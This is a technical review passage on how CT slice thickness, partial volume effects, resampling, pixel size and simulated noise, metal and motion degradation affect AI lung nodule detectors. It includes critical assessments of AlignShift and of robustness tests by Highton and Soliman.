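The reconstruction kernel sets the sharpness within each slice. *Task‐based evaluation of axial and multiplanar reconstructions in computed tomography* (Monnin, Viry and colleagues, 2026) found on three recent scanners that sharpness from one slice to the next depends mainly on slice thickness. Screening centres mostly use thin slices. In a worldwide survey, *CT acquisition protocols in lung cancer screening*, thickness ranged from 0.625 to 1.5 mm, and 43 of 67 responses included 1 mm. Outside screening, 5 mm slices are still common, partly because thin ones take more storage and time, according to *An Anisotropic Cross-View Texture Transfer with Multi-Reference Non-Local Attention* (2025). Going from 1 mm to 5 mm slices can lower a commercial product's sensitivity by about 12 percentage points.

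### Partial volume

A voxel that covers both lesion and lung takes the average of their HU values. This is the partial volume effect. If the lesion fills a length $\ell$ of a slice of thickness $T$, the remaining contrast at that point is

$$C = C_0 \times \frac{\ell}{T}$$

where $C_0$ is the true contrast between the lesion and the lung.

Consider a 4 mm sphere centred in a 5 mm slice. A line through its middle passes through 4 mm of lesion, so the centre keeps 80% of its contrast. Nearer the rim the line is shorter. The average over the whole cross-section is the sphere's volume divided by the volume of slice behind it:

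$$\frac{\tfrac{4}{3}\pi \times 2^3}{\pi \times 2^2 \times 5} \approx 0.53$$

If the boundary between two slices runs through the middle of the sphere, each slice contains at most 2 mm of lesion, and the contrast at the centre falls to 40% of its full value. The table applies these factors to the phantom used by Tsuchiya and colleagues, with lung at −900 HU.

| 4 mm nodule | Solid | Ground-glass |
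|---|---|---|
| True density | 100 HU | −630 HU |
| Centred in a 5 mm slice, at its centre | −100 HU | −684 HU |
| Centred, averaged over its cross-section | −367 HU | −756 HU |
| Split between two slices, at its centre | −500 HU | −792 HU |

The split solid nodule appears as dense as a subsolid one, so thick slices can change a nodule's apparent type as well as hide it. The result also depends on where the slice boundaries happen to fall relative to the nodule. Overlapping slices limit the loss of contrast in the worst case. With 5 mm slices every 2.5 mm, one slice always contains at least 3.25 mm of the sphere's central line, which preserves 65% of the contrast.

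Noise raises some voxel values and lowers others without changing their expected value, so averaging over a lesion recovers much of the signal. But partial volume lowers the expected value itself, which averaging within the slice cannot restore. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) uses this difference to explain why simulated 5 mm slices cut a detector's sensitivity from 45.2% to 26.2%.

Thick slices do have an advantage, which is that they collect more photons per voxel. With filtered back projection, noise is proportional to $1/\sqrt{D \times T}$, where $D$ is the dose, so a 5 mm slice has 45% of the noise of a 1 mm slice. Monnin, Sfameni and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal slice thickness for object detection with longitudinal partial volume effects*, worked out the best compromise. They treated a lesion as a rod of length $L$, considered the slice that contains most of it, and averaged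 over all positions. For slices that do not overlap, the expected contrast is

$$\bar{C} = C_0\,\lambda\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{4}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{L}{T} \le 2$$

Dividing the contrast by the noise gives a contrast-to-noise ratio that peaks at $\lambda = 4/3$, where the slice is three quarters as thick as the lesion is long. For a sphere of diameter $d$, the paper sets $L = \pi d/4$, which puts the best thickness at about $0.6d$, or 2.4 mm for a 4 mm nodule. The peak is fairly flat, so a slice twice as thick as the best one needs only 28% more dose to reach the same ratio. In the paper's phantom measurements, the formula worked well except for the shortest rod in the thickest slices, where the contrast was up to 50% lower than predicted, for unknown reasons.

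Detectors find more small lung nodules in 1 mm slices than in 5 mm slices, although by this formula a 4 mm nodule has an 18% higher contrast-to-noise ratio in the 5 mm slice. This is probably because noise is rarely the main obstacle to detecting a solid nodule, whose contrast with the lung is about 1,000 HU, and because a detector can combine several thin slices, which together contain all the information in the thick slice and also show the nodule's shape in depth. The formula fits faint lesions in soft tissue better. Monnin and colleagues cite a study of liver lesions under 5 mm in which radiologists found 90% with 2.5 mm slices, 95% with 5 mm, 65% with 7.5 mm and 42% with 10 mm.

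### Resampling artefacts

The second problem arises when software prepares a thick-slice scan for a detector designed for a fine grid. The software has to fill in the missing slices, usually by linear interpolation (a weighted average of the two nearest slices) or by repeating the nearest slice. The table lists points along the central line of the solid 4 mm sphere, from its centre outwards in depth. The sphere is centred in a 5 mm slice.

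| Distance from the centre | 0 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm | 3 mm | 4 mm | 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 1 mm slices | 100 | 100 | −400 | −900 | −900 | −900 |
| 5 mm slices, linear interpolation | −100 | −260 | −420 | −580 | −740 | −900 |
| 5 mm slices, nearest slice | −100 | −100 | −100 | −900 | −900 | −900 |

Linear interpolation stretches the sphere into a spindle that fades out over 5 mm on each side. Repeating the nearest slice turns it into a flat-ended block. Neither shape exists in the patient, but a 3D detector's filters respond to shape in depth and process these artefacts the same way as anatomy. A stretched nodule may look more like a short piece of vessel.

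In *AlignShift*, Yang and colleagues compare thin and thick scans of the same person, both resampled to the same spacing. The ordinary cross-sections look almost identical, but the side and front views of the thick scan have obvious artefacts. The researchers suspect this is why 3D networks tend to do better on thin slices and 2D networks on thick ones.

The same problem occurs when scanner software creates side and front views from a stack of slices. In the 2026 phantom study by Monnin and colleagues, these views on a Canon scanner had 72% of the original slices' resolution when the slices were thinner than 1 mm, and 40% when they were 2 to 3 mm thick. On a GE scanner, the figures were 60% and 30%. These results are for a sharp kernel, which makes the mismatch worse because it sharpens the image only within the slice.

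Most direct evidence on interpolation comes from segmentation, where a model outlines a lesion instead of boxing it. Hamghalam, Do and Simpson (2023), in *Attention-based CT Scan Interpolation for Lesion Segmentation of Colorectal Liver Metastases*, filled in slices for liver scans with 5 and 7.5 mm spacing. In their examples, small lesions disappeared from linearly interpolated slices, and repeating the nearest slice changed the size of a tumour. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their volumes. A 3D network scored 0.67 for tumours with nearest-slice filling, 0.68 with linear interpolation and 0.78 with an interpolation network trained to preserve lesions. It scored above 0.95 for the liver itself with every method. *MNet++* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with tumour scores falling faster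 than liver scores as slice spacing grows.

A European guide to segmentation in the *ESR Essentials* series recommends converting thin slices to thick ones when a dataset contains both, and warns that the opposite conversion "may introduce fictitious information". Converting to thick slices makes the dataset consistent but discards the detail that helps most with small nodules.

### Pixel size

The field of view and the matrix size (the number of pixels across) determine the pixel width within a slice. With a 512 × 512 matrix, a 6 mm nodule is about 15 pixels wide in a 200 mm field and about 8 in a 400 mm field.

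Smaller pixels do not always add detail. Pixels of width $p$ can represent patterns of up to $1/(2p)$ cycles per millimetre, which is 0.64 for the 400 mm field. The Siemens kernel B50f, described above, removes 90% of the contrast at 0.57 cycles per millimetre. With that kernel, a narrower field mostly samples the same blurred image with more pixels. An edge-enhancing kernel preserves finer patterns, so a wide field, with its larger pixels, is more likely to lose some of them.

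The effect of pixel size on a detector depends on how the software prepares each slice. Some software resamples to a fixed pixel width in millimetres, as Highton and colleagues did, so a 6 mm nodule always covers the same number of pixels. Other software resizes every slice to the same number of pixels. Yang and colleagues resized theirs to 512 × 512, which doesn't change a slice that is already that size, whatever its field of view. With this method, a 10 mm lesion can be from 10 to 57 pixels wide across the range of pixel sizes in DeepLesion.

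With this second method, a 5 mm nodule in a 250 mm field and an 8 mm nodule in a 400 mm field are both about 10 pixels wide. The detector cannot tell which is larger from the number of pixels alone, although guidelines may recommend different follow-up for them. Randomly enlarging and shrinking the training images, as Yang and colleagues did, makes a detector more tolerant of changes in scale. Software that measures the nodule still needs the true pixel size from the scan's file.

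Resizing can also make small lesions too small to detect reliably. Some DeepLesion slices have 768 × 768 pixels. With a 400 mm field of view, shrinking such a slice to 512 × 512 reduces the width of a 4 mm lesion from 7.7 to 5.1 pixels. A typical backbone then halves the resolution several times. After three halvings, each position on the feature map covers 8 × 8 pixels, an area larger than the lesion.

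Cheng, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified 2D Framework for DeepLesion Detection, Segmentation and Short Report Generation*, designed a detector to avoid this loss. Each time the grid shrinks, the network moves every 2 × 2 block of values into extra channels instead of discarding some of the values. Its mean average precision was 70.1% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, which is not comparable with the sensitivities that most DeepLesion papers report.

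Field of view seems to matter little for measuring nodules. The review *Factors influencing the outcome of volumetry tools for pulmonary nodule analysis* found that thinner slices improved volume measurements in all but one of the studies that tested them, while field of view had no significant effect. The review attributes this to resolution already being much better within a slice than in depth. These results apply to measurement software and do not cover detectors that resize every slice to one grid.

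### AlignShift

Differences in slice thickness cause a similar scale problem in depth. Yang and colleagues designed AlignShift so that one network could handle both thin and thick slices.

It builds on the temporal shift module (TSM), an earlier method for video. Inside a network, each slice has many feature channels, which are maps of different learned patterns. TSM replaces some of a slice's channels with those of the slice above and some with those of the slice below, and leaves the rest in place. An ordinary 2D filter then combines all the channels, which mixes information from three slices. The shift adds no weights, so the network can start from weights learned on photographs. But TSM always shifts by one whole slice, whatever the slice thickness.

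AlignShift shifts by a fixed physical distance $r$ instead, which the researchers set to 2 mm. It works as follows:

1. If the slices are 2 mm thick or thinner, software resamples the scan to 2 mm. If they are thicker, it leaves them alone.
2. The network computes the fraction $\alpha = r/s$, where $s$ is the slice thickness after the first step.
3. For the channels that shift in one direction, it replaces the features $x_i$ of slice $i$ with a mixture of that slice and its neighbour, called a virtual slice:

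$$x_i' = \alpha\,x_{i+1} + (1-\alpha)\,x_i$$

4. It does the same in the other direction with $x_{i-1}$, leaves the remaining channels unchanged, and applies the 2D filter.

For a thin scan, $\alpha$ is 1, so the shifted channels come entirely from the neighbouring slice and the network works in 3D. For a 5 mm scan, $\alpha$ is 0.4, so they contain 40% of the neighbour and 60% of the slice itself. As slices get thicker, $\alpha$ approaches 0 and the network becomes almost 2D. AlignShift interpolates only between features, and only in some channels, so the original slices enter the network undistorted. It cannot restore contrast removed by partial-volume averaging.

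The researchers compared AlignShift with TSM and with a 2.5D detector, for which they resampled every scan to 2 mm. The table gives the average sensitivity on DeepLesion at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 false positives per image.

| Detector | Input slices | Thin scans | Thick scans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5D | 3 | 82.9% | 81.3% | 1.6 |
| 2.5D | 7 | 85.2% | 81.1% | 4.1 |
| TSM | 3 | 83.8% | 79.8% | 4.0 |
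| TSM | 7 | 86.9% | 83.3% | 3.5 |
| AlignShift | 3 | 83.8% | 83.0% | 0.8 |
| AlignShift | 7 | 88.0% | 86.1% | 2.0 |

With seven slices, the gap between thin and thick scans was 4.1 points for the 2.5D detector and about half that for AlignShift. These gaps are not purely due to thickness, since the two groups contain different patients. The test set has only about 2,450 lesions in each group, so chance could change a gap by around 2 points in either direction.

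Comparing detectors on the same thick scans is more informative. Increasing the input from three to seven slices did not help the 2.5D detector on these scans, but it raised AlignShift's sensitivity by 3.1 points. Neighbouring thick slices evidently contain useful information that the 2.5D detector could not extract from resampled scans. AlignShift also beat TSM by 1.2 points on thin scans. The two methods perform exactly the same operation on thin scans, so the difference must come from training or chance. Perhaps the shared weights no longer had to handle distorted thick scans.

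Later detectors have beaten these scores. *Asymmetric 3D Context Fusion for Universal Lesion Detection* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced A3D, which learns a separate weight for every pair of input slices. With seven slices, A3D averaged 88.1%, compared with 87.1% for AlignShift, even though it resampled all scans to 2 mm. *SATr* (2022) improved both detectors by adding an attention mechanism across slices. With three slices, *DiffULD* (2023) reached 86.0%, compared with 83.3% for AlignShift.

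Higher average scores do not show that newer detectors perform better on thick slices. The A3D paper does not report results for thin and thick scans separately, so all of its gain could have come from one group. The paper describes adapting to slice thickness as a separate improvement that could still be added to A3D.

### Thickness tests on the same patients

To isolate the effect of slice thickness, a test has to use the same patients at every thickness. In *Performance of a deep-learning-based lung nodule detection system*, Higashibori, Fukumoto and colleagues (2025) tested a Fujifilm product on scans of 63 patients from an ultra-high-resolution Canon scanner, whose sensor elements are 0.25 mm wide. They reconstructed the scans with slices of 5, 1 and 0.25 mm. Two radiologists marked 180 nodules larger than 4 mm on the 1 mm slices, then added eight that they had missed but the product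 had found.

| | 5 mm | 1 mm | 0.25 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 188 nodules | 79.8% | 91.5% | 86.7% |
| 121 nodules of 4 to 10 mm | 72.7% | 89.3% | 81.8% |
| 67 larger nodules | 92.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 100 subsolid nodules | 69.0% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| 88 solid nodules | 92.0% | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| False positives per scan | 2.8 | 5.2 | 4.7 |

Fujifilm's product found 22 fewer nodules on 5 mm slices than on 1 mm slices. Small nodules account for 20 of these and subsolid nodules for 18 (the groups overlap), as expected from partial volume effects. Fujifilm recommends 5 mm slices for this product, so a manufacturer's recommended setting does not necessarily give the highest sensitivity.

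The 0.25 mm slices were no better than the 1 mm slices and may have been worse. The researchers found no significant difference (p = 0.14), but their test treated the two sets of results as if they came from different nodules, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The square-root rule predicts twice as much noise in a 0.25 mm slice as in a 1 mm slice at the same dose, although iterative reconstruction removes some of it. The product's training data also contained no slices this thin. The mean dose index was 17.8 milligray, more than ten times the European recommendation for screening, so noise would probably be a bigger problem in a screening scan.

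The gain in resolution was also limited to depth. The researchers used a 512 × 512 matrix because larger ones would have overloaded the hospital's servers. The field of view averaged 365 mm, so the average pixel was 0.71 mm wide, almost three times the slice thickness. The study therefore did not test the finest images the scanner can produce.

Small changes among thin slices seem to matter less, since Mao and colleagues found no significant difference between 1 and 2 mm.

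The product made far fewer false marks on 5 mm slices, so it might have lost some sensitivity because its confidence scores were lower, which a lower threshold could correct. A test of another product suggests that changing the threshold would not be enough. *Deep Learning-Based Slice Thickness Reduction for Computer-Aided Detection of Lung Nodules* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested software from the Korean company VUNO, where some of the researchers work, on 5 mm screening scans. Allowing four false positives per scan instead of two raised the software's sensitivity only from 82.6% to 85.4%.

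Retraining does not fully solve the problem either. In their 2018 study, Narayanan and colleagues also averaged neighbouring slices of the same 1.25 mm LUNA16 scans to imitate thicker ones, and retrained their detector at each thickness. The LUNA16 score was 0.496 at 1.25 mm, 0.513 at 2.5 mm, 0.418 at 5 mm and 0.277 at 10 mm. Averaging is a good approximation of thicker slices. In the phantom study *Volume assessment accuracy in computed tomography*, averaged slices differed from real thick slices by about 0.3 HU.

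The training scans always matched the test scans in thickness, so distribution shift cannot explain the drop at 5 mm. The first stage of the detector, which proposes candidates, still found 92% of nodules at 5 mm, about as many as at 1.25 mm. The drop came from the second stage, which relies more on shape to separate nodules from vessels and other structures. This was an older design with hand-crafted features, and the drop might be smaller with a modern network.

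Jeong and colleagues instead used a neural network, trained on pairs of thick and thin scans, to convert the 5 mm slices into artificial 1 mm slices. At two false positives per scan, the product's sensitivity rose from 82.6% to 91.6%. For nodules under 6 mm, it rose from 80.3% to 89.9%. They also cite an earlier study by Park and colleagues, in which a detector's sensitivity was 79.2% on 5 mm slices, 88.9% on artificial 1 mm slices and 92.0% on real ones.

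The artificial slices recovered about three quarters of the difference in that earlier study, even though they contain no new measurements of the patient. Much of the loss on 5 mm slices may therefore come from giving a detector images unlike its training data, rather than from permanently lost information. Artificial slices also helped radiologists in *Spatial resolution enhancement using deep learning improves chest disease diagnosis*, where four readers found 21 to 26% of solid nodules on real 5 mm slices, 37 to 39% on artificial 1 mm slices and 44 to 46% on real 1 mm slices.

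The conversion can also cause the product to miss a nodule. Jeong and colleagues show a ground-glass nodule that the product detected on the 5 mm slices but missed on the artificial ones, where the nodule appeared to touch a vessel. Their 91.6% probably overestimates sensitivity for all nodules, because the radiologists marked the reference nodules on the 5 mm slices and so left out any that partial volume had made invisible to them.

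## Testing with simulated image degradation

Hospitals rarely have the raw data needed to reconstruct old scans with new settings, so researchers often simulate the degradation instead. They degrade finished images with software, run the detector again and score it against the original annotations. This keeps the patient and the labels the same, costs little, and can imitate conditions that a hospital has not yet encountered. But simulated changes can differ greatly from real ones, and some published tests contain mistakes that limit the conclusions they support.

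### Adding noise to a finished scan

Highton and colleagues developed a method for hospitals that want to test a product without access to its network or training data. It needs only a few annotated local scans and works as follows:

1. Convert the HU values to attenuation and remove the existing noise with total variation denoising, which flattens small fluctuations but keeps strong edges.
2. Compute the projections that a scanner would have measured. Image files often lack the scanner's geometry, so the method assumes a fan beam 60 degrees wide and 1,500 sensors.
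3. Add random photon noise and electronic noise to the projections.
4. Reconstruct the image with filtered back projection.
5. Compare the power spectrum of the simulated noise with that of the noise removed in step 1, in 100 patches of the central slice. Adjust the number of photons, the electronic noise and the number of projection angles until the spectra match as closely as possible.
6. Reduce the number of photons until the noise reaches the desired standard deviation.

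The standard formula for step 3, which Liu, Corino and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification using Radiomics*, also use, is

$$S_{\text{noisy}} = \ln\frac{Q_0}{P\left(Q_0\,e^{-S_0}\right) + G(\sigma)}$$

$S_0$ is the noise-free attenuation along a ray, and $Q_0$ is the number of photons that would reach the sensor with nothing in the way. $P$ draws a random photon count with the given average, and $G$ draws the electronic noise. The formula simulates a count and then takes the logarithm, as a scanner does.

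The formula printed by Highton and colleagues is different:

$$S_{\text{noisy}} = S_0 + P\left(Q_0\,e^{-S_0}\right) + G(\sigma)$$

The printed formula adds a photon count to an attenuation, which cannot be right. For one scan, the researchers chose $Q_0 = 2.5 \times 10^6$. If $S_0$ is 5, about 16,800 photons get through. The standard formula then gives 5 with a typical error of 0.008, but the printed one gives about 16,850. The printed formula would also reduce the noise as the dose fell, but the published images get noisier, so the software probably used the standard formula and the mistake is only in the text.

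The method has two important weaknesses. None of its three adjustable settings changes the sharp filter it uses for reconstruction, so the simulated noise may not match the coarse noise of a smooth kernel or of iterative reconstruction. It also treats everything outside the field of view as air. Screening scans often leave out part of the chest wall, so the simulation overestimates how many photons get through at some angles and adds too little noise.

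A simpler approach is to add noise directly to the image. Suppose the original noise has variance $\sigma_0^2$ and the aim is to imitate a fraction $f$ of the dose. The total variance should then be $\sigma_0^2/f$, and the scan already contains $\sigma_0^2$, so the variance to add is

$$\sigma_{\text{added}}^2 = \left(\frac{1}{f} - 1\right)\sigma_0^2$$

Halving the dose therefore requires added noise as strong as the original, and a quarter of the dose requires 1.73 times as much. The raw-data formula that Liu, Corino and colleagues quote contains the same factor. If $N$ photons get through along a ray at the original dose, the variance to add to that ray is

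$$\left(\frac{1}{f}-1\right)\frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{1+f}{f}\,\frac{N_e}{N}\right)$$

where $N_e$ represents the electronic noise. The last bracket is close to 1 when many photons arrive, but grows quickly when the dose is low or the patient is large.

The texture of the added noise matters too. Random numbers drawn separately for each voxel have a flat spectrum and the same strength everywhere, unlike real CT noise. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics*, avoided this problem by using 50 chest scans that each came with a realistic version at 10% of the dose. They subtracted one version from the other to obtain a noise image, then scaled it to imitate other doses. The scaling factor for 25% of the dose is $\sqrt{3/9} = 0.58$. Scaling preserves the texture but probably understates electronic noise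 at the lowest doses.

They also found that low doses can change average HU values as well as add noise. At 3% of the dose, software that identifies fatty livers from their mean density was right in 88% of patients, and in 96% after the researchers corrected for the average shift. One likely cause is the logarithm used to convert photon counts to attenuation. If a ray has an expected count of $N$, random variation raises its average measured attenuation by about $1/(2N)$, which is negligible for 10,000 photons but not for ten. Adding zero-mean noise to the finished image cannot reproduce this shift.

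Liu, Corino and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance to check how closely three simulations resembled real low-dose scans from LIDC-IDRI. This measure compares the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. Undegraded standard-dose scans scored 1.15. Scans with noise from the standard formula scored 4.07, and scans from a network trained to imitate a validated noise simulation scored 4.67, so both simulations moved the images further from the real ones. The third method, a CycleGAN network that learned from unpaired real low-dose scans, scored 0.17. The researchers selected the version of this network with the lowest distance, which partly explains its advantage.

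All three sets of simulated images still helped train a classifier of nodule malignancy. Its sensitivity on real low-dose scans was 57% after training on undegraded scans and 66%, 68% and 74% after training on the three simulated sets. The 74% figure may be too high, because the CycleGAN that produced those images was trained on all the low-dose scans, including the test scans. A simulation can evidently improve training even if it is not realistic enough to measure how much performance a detector would lose.

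### Weighted degradation scores

Highton and colleagues summarise the results at several levels of severity in one number:

$$\text{Deg} = \frac{\sum_s w_s\,(M_{\text{clean}} - M_s)}{\sum_s w_s}$$

$M_{\text{clean}}$ is performance on the original images, $M_s$ is performance at severity level $s$, and $w_s$ is the weight of that level. A score of 0.1 means that the detector's performance fell by 0.1 on average, for example from a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.7 to 0.6.

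The researchers trained four models on 570 LUNA16 scans and tested them on 30 others. One model was a RetinaNet. The other three were segmentation models (two versions of 3D-UNet and one nnU-Net), whose outlines the researchers converted into boxes.

| Model | mAP on original scans | Noise | Metal | Motion, increasing rotation | Motion, closer to the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
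| 3D-UNet | 0.549 | 0.067 | 0.243 | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| 3D-UNet, augmented training | 0.591 | 0.068 | 0.231 | 0.023 | 0.052 |
| nnU-Net | 0.660 | 0.085 | 0.264 | 0.038 | 0.015 |

RetinaNet appears almost unaffected by noise, but this result depends heavily on how the noise levels are weighted. An earlier benchmark for brain MRI used $w_s = (2/3)^s$. For noise, Highton and colleagues replaced these weights with ones based on how common each noise level is in LUNA16, where the most common level was 4 HU. They list only six weights (0.221, 0.044, 0.006 and three zeros) for seven levels from 10 to 500 HU. The missing seventh is presumably also zero. The table converts the weights into shares and uses the square-root rule to estimate the dose each level represents, relative to a typical LUNA16 scan.

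| Noise level | 10 HU | 20 HU | 50 HU | 100 HU and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight, LUNA16 weights | 82% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| Share of the weight, older weights (five levels) | 38% | 26% | 17% | 19% |
| Approximate dose | 16% | 4% | 0.6% | 0.2% or less |

About four fifths of the noise score comes from the mildest noise level. If RetinaNet detected no lesions at noise levels of 100 HU and above, its score would not change. With the older weights, the same failure would add 0.13 to the score. Highton and colleagues describe RetinaNet as very robust to noise. That may be true at every level, but a score of 0.001 is good evidence of robustness only at the mildest level.

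The noise levels from 20 HU up have only 18% of the weight. It is reasonable to ignore levels that no hospital would produce, but this range includes the noise expected at the ultra-low dose at which three commercial products lost 0.07 to 0.11 in sensitivity. That dose multiplied the noise by about six, which here would mean roughly 25 HU. Basing the weights on existing scans also conflicts with one of the method's stated aims, to test for future changes that a hospital's current scans do not reflect.

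Another problem with comparing the models is that some of RetinaNet's apparent advantage may come from how mAP treats confidence scores. RetinaNet's mAP does not fall if noise lowers all its confidence scores together. The converted segmentation models give every box a confidence of 100%, so they are tested at a single operating point and lose mAP whenever noise pushes a nodule below their internal threshold. The choice of measure also changed the ranking of the segmentation models. When Highton and colleagues scored the outlines directly, nnU-Net had the lowest noise degradation of these models (0.031), but after conversion to boxes it had the highest (0.085).

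A low degradation score can also be misleading if the model performs poorly to begin with. In a separate test on liver scans, the researchers clipped the input of one 3D-UNet to between −60 and 160 HU. Noise of 50 HU covers nearly a quarter of that range, and the noise score rose from 0.123 to 0.217. But clipping also raised the Dice score on clean images from 0.808 to 0.908. Subtracting the noise scores from these Dice scores leaves 0.685 without clipping and 0.691 with it, so on average the model with the worse noise score was just as accurate on noisy images.

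### Metal and motion

Metal implants block so many photons that rays through them become very noisy. Filtered back projection then spreads the errors along those rays, producing bright and dark streaks. Highton and colleagues simulated this by placing a steel cylinder of 20,000 HU in the spine. That value corresponds to an attenuation of 3.8 per centimetre, so a cylinder 15 mm thick lets through about 0.3% of the photons that reach it. Photon noise on those rays is 17 times as high as it would be without the cylinder.

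RetinaNet's mAP fell by 0.228, almost a third, and the other models' fell slightly more. This drop is much larger than the one for noise, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The researchers did not base the weights for metal on real scans, so severe cases presumably count for much more than they do in the noise score. They also ran the cylinder through every slice with an annotated nodule and 15 mm beyond, whereas a short implant in a real patient might affect only some of the nodules. The streaks from the small implants resembled ones in LUNA16, while those from the largest were worse than any the researchers saw there.

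The simulation also leaves out beam hardening because it uses only one attenuation value for each material. In real scans, metal absorbs low-energy X-rays more strongly than high-energy ones, which causes additional dark bands.

To simulate motion, the researchers rotated all the slices on one side of a chosen position, as if the patient had tilted between two slices. In one series they increased the angle, and in the other they kept it at 10 degrees and moved the break closer to the nodule. RetinaNet's score fell by only 0.003 in the first series and 0.023 in the second. Small losses are unsurprising because the nodule stays intact and a detector relies mostly on the nodule's immediate surroundings. When the break fell at the edge of a nodule, some results even improved, because the artificial boundary marked where the nodule ended. Highton and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the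 break's position at random.

Breathing and heartbeat move the lung while the scanner is still collecting data for a slice, which can blur or duplicate vessels and nodules. Highton and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists found such artefacts serious enough to affect interpretation in 30% of outpatient scans, but their own simulation does not include these artefacts. *Robustness evaluation of CAD systems for lung nodule segmentation* (2024) used noise and motion artefacts designed with a radiologist, and found that lung nodule models performed well with the noise but less well with the motion. The small motion scores of Highton and colleagues are therefore not good evidence that models will work well for patients who cannot hold their breath.

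### A test on 21 scans

In *Beyond Benchmarks* (March 2026), Soliman proposed a simpler test that a small hospital could run without raw data. He took 21 LIDC-IDRI scans with 126 nodules, added random noise or averaged neighbouring slices, and ran a published RetinaNet at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from his counts.

| Images | Nodules found | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
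|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 45.2% | 37 to 54% |
| Noise for 50% dose | 53 | 42.1% | 34 to 51% |
| Noise for 25% dose | 52 | 41.3% | 33 to 50% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 | 41.3% | 33 to 50% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 | 26.2% | 19 to 34% |

Soliman concludes that slice thickness limits detection more than noise does. The drop at 5 mm is probably real. Every row covers the same nodules, so the drop should be judged by how many nodules the detector lost and how many it gained. Even if it had missed all 33 of the nodules found at 5 mm on the original images, the difference would have a p-value of about 0.01. The drop also appeared at every confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and tests on real 5 mm slices also showed a drop.

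The smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a real effect of noise would be strongest if the detector lost five nodules and gained none, but even then p would be 0.06. The results also don't rule out a substantial loss. If the detector lost ten nodules and gained five, for example, the 95% interval for the loss would run from −2 to 10 percentage points.

All these calculations treat the nodules as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The detector tends to find or miss nodules in the same scan together, and in one scan it missed all ten under every condition. With six nodules per scan and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the intervals would be about 1.6 times as wide, giving a range of roughly 32 to 59% for the original images.

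The 3 mm condition was also very mild because its actual slice spacing was 2.5 mm, within the range of the detector's training data.

#### The noise rule

The doses in the table are uncertain. Soliman made the standard deviation of the added noise proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, but that rule applies to the total noise, and the scans already contained some noise. He does not give the constant of proportionality. The table shows the results if the constant equals the standard deviation of the original noise, with all noise levels expressed as multiples of the original.

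| Intended dose | Noise that should be added | Noise added under Soliman's rule | Dose imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.41 | 33% |
| 25% | 1.73 | 2.00 | 20% |

Under this assumption, the test was harsher than the labels suggest, and the rule would add noise even when the dose stays the same. With a smaller constant, the test could have been milder. The results therefore do not show how the detector would perform at half or a quarter of the dose.

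#### The baseline

The baseline of 45.2% is suspiciously low, because about 16 of the 21 test scans were probably in the detector's training data. The detector was trained on nine of the ten subsets of LUNA16, which includes 87% of the LIDC-IDRI scans. Soliman nevertheless describes the test scans as an external dataset and attributes the poor result to the gap between development and deployment.

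NVIDIA's *monai_lung_nodule_ct_detection*, which describes this detector, reports 100% sensitivity on the held-out validation subset. That figure counts boxes with any confidence score and uses an IoU threshold of 0.1, so some drop at a threshold of 0.5 is normal, but a drop to 45% on mostly familiar scans is hard to explain by these differences in scoring.

The number of nodules is also oddly high. Soliman used the same three-of-four rule as LUNA16, which has 1.3 nodules per scan, so 21 typical scans would contain about 28. He counted 126, or six per scan. He may have happened to choose scans with many nodules, or the software may have counted different radiologists' outlines of the same nodule as separate nodules. At about four outlines per nodule, 28 nodules would be counted as about 112.

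Errors in preparing the images could explain the missed nodules. NVIDIA instructs users to resample each scan to a fixed voxel size, a step that Soliman does not mention. It also warns that the correct setting for the direction of the coordinate axes depends on the dataset. If this setting is wrong, the detector can find a nodule but report it in the wrong place. In one of Soliman's scans, the detector made high-confidence marks that did not coincide with the annotated nodules. He checked the orientation of the scans and interpreted the mismatch as a localisation failure, but a coordinate error would look the same.

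Soliman's lenient matching rule makes the low baseline even more surprising. Soliman counted a mark as a hit if it was within 15 mm of a nodule's centre, and says this follows LUNA16. But in LUNA16, Setio and colleagues required the mark to lie within the nodule's radius, which is 3 mm for a 6 mm nodule. The largest LUNA16 nodule is 28.3 mm across, so 15 mm exceeds the radius of every nodule in the dataset. Any hit under LUNA16's rule therefore also counts under Soliman's, so sensitivity under LUNA16's rule would be the same or lower.

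The wide radius probably added few hits by chance. A sphere with a radius of 15 mm has a volume of 14 cm³, so a random mark in 5-litre lungs has only a 0.3% chance of falling inside it. But a mark on a vessel near a nodule would count as a detection, and Soliman does not report false positives, which might have revealed such errors.

The comparison between conditions is more trustworthy than the baseline, since any mistake in preparation probably affected all five conditions. But it covers only the nodules that the detector could find. If a coordinate error hid half of the nodules, the other half may not be representative.

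### Simulated and real kernels

Soliman's June 2026 study of paired kernels provides a rare check on simulation because it includes both real and simulated kernels. The simulated kernel changed the measured nodule diameter by about 1 mm on average, compared with 0.27 mm for the real kernel change.

For texture, the simulation erred in the opposite direction and understated the change. Soliman measured the balance of fine and coarse detail in small patches of each image. The real kernel change shifted this measure about eight times as much as the simulated one. The real change also made the fine-grained noise about five times stronger.

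A hospital that relied on this simulation would expect too many changes in nodule size and too few problems with texture. It might therefore miss a failure like that of AVIEW LCS, the product that labelled uncalcified nodules as calcified in images from a sharp kernel. Making the simulation stronger or weaker overall would not correct it, because that would improve one effect and worsen the other.

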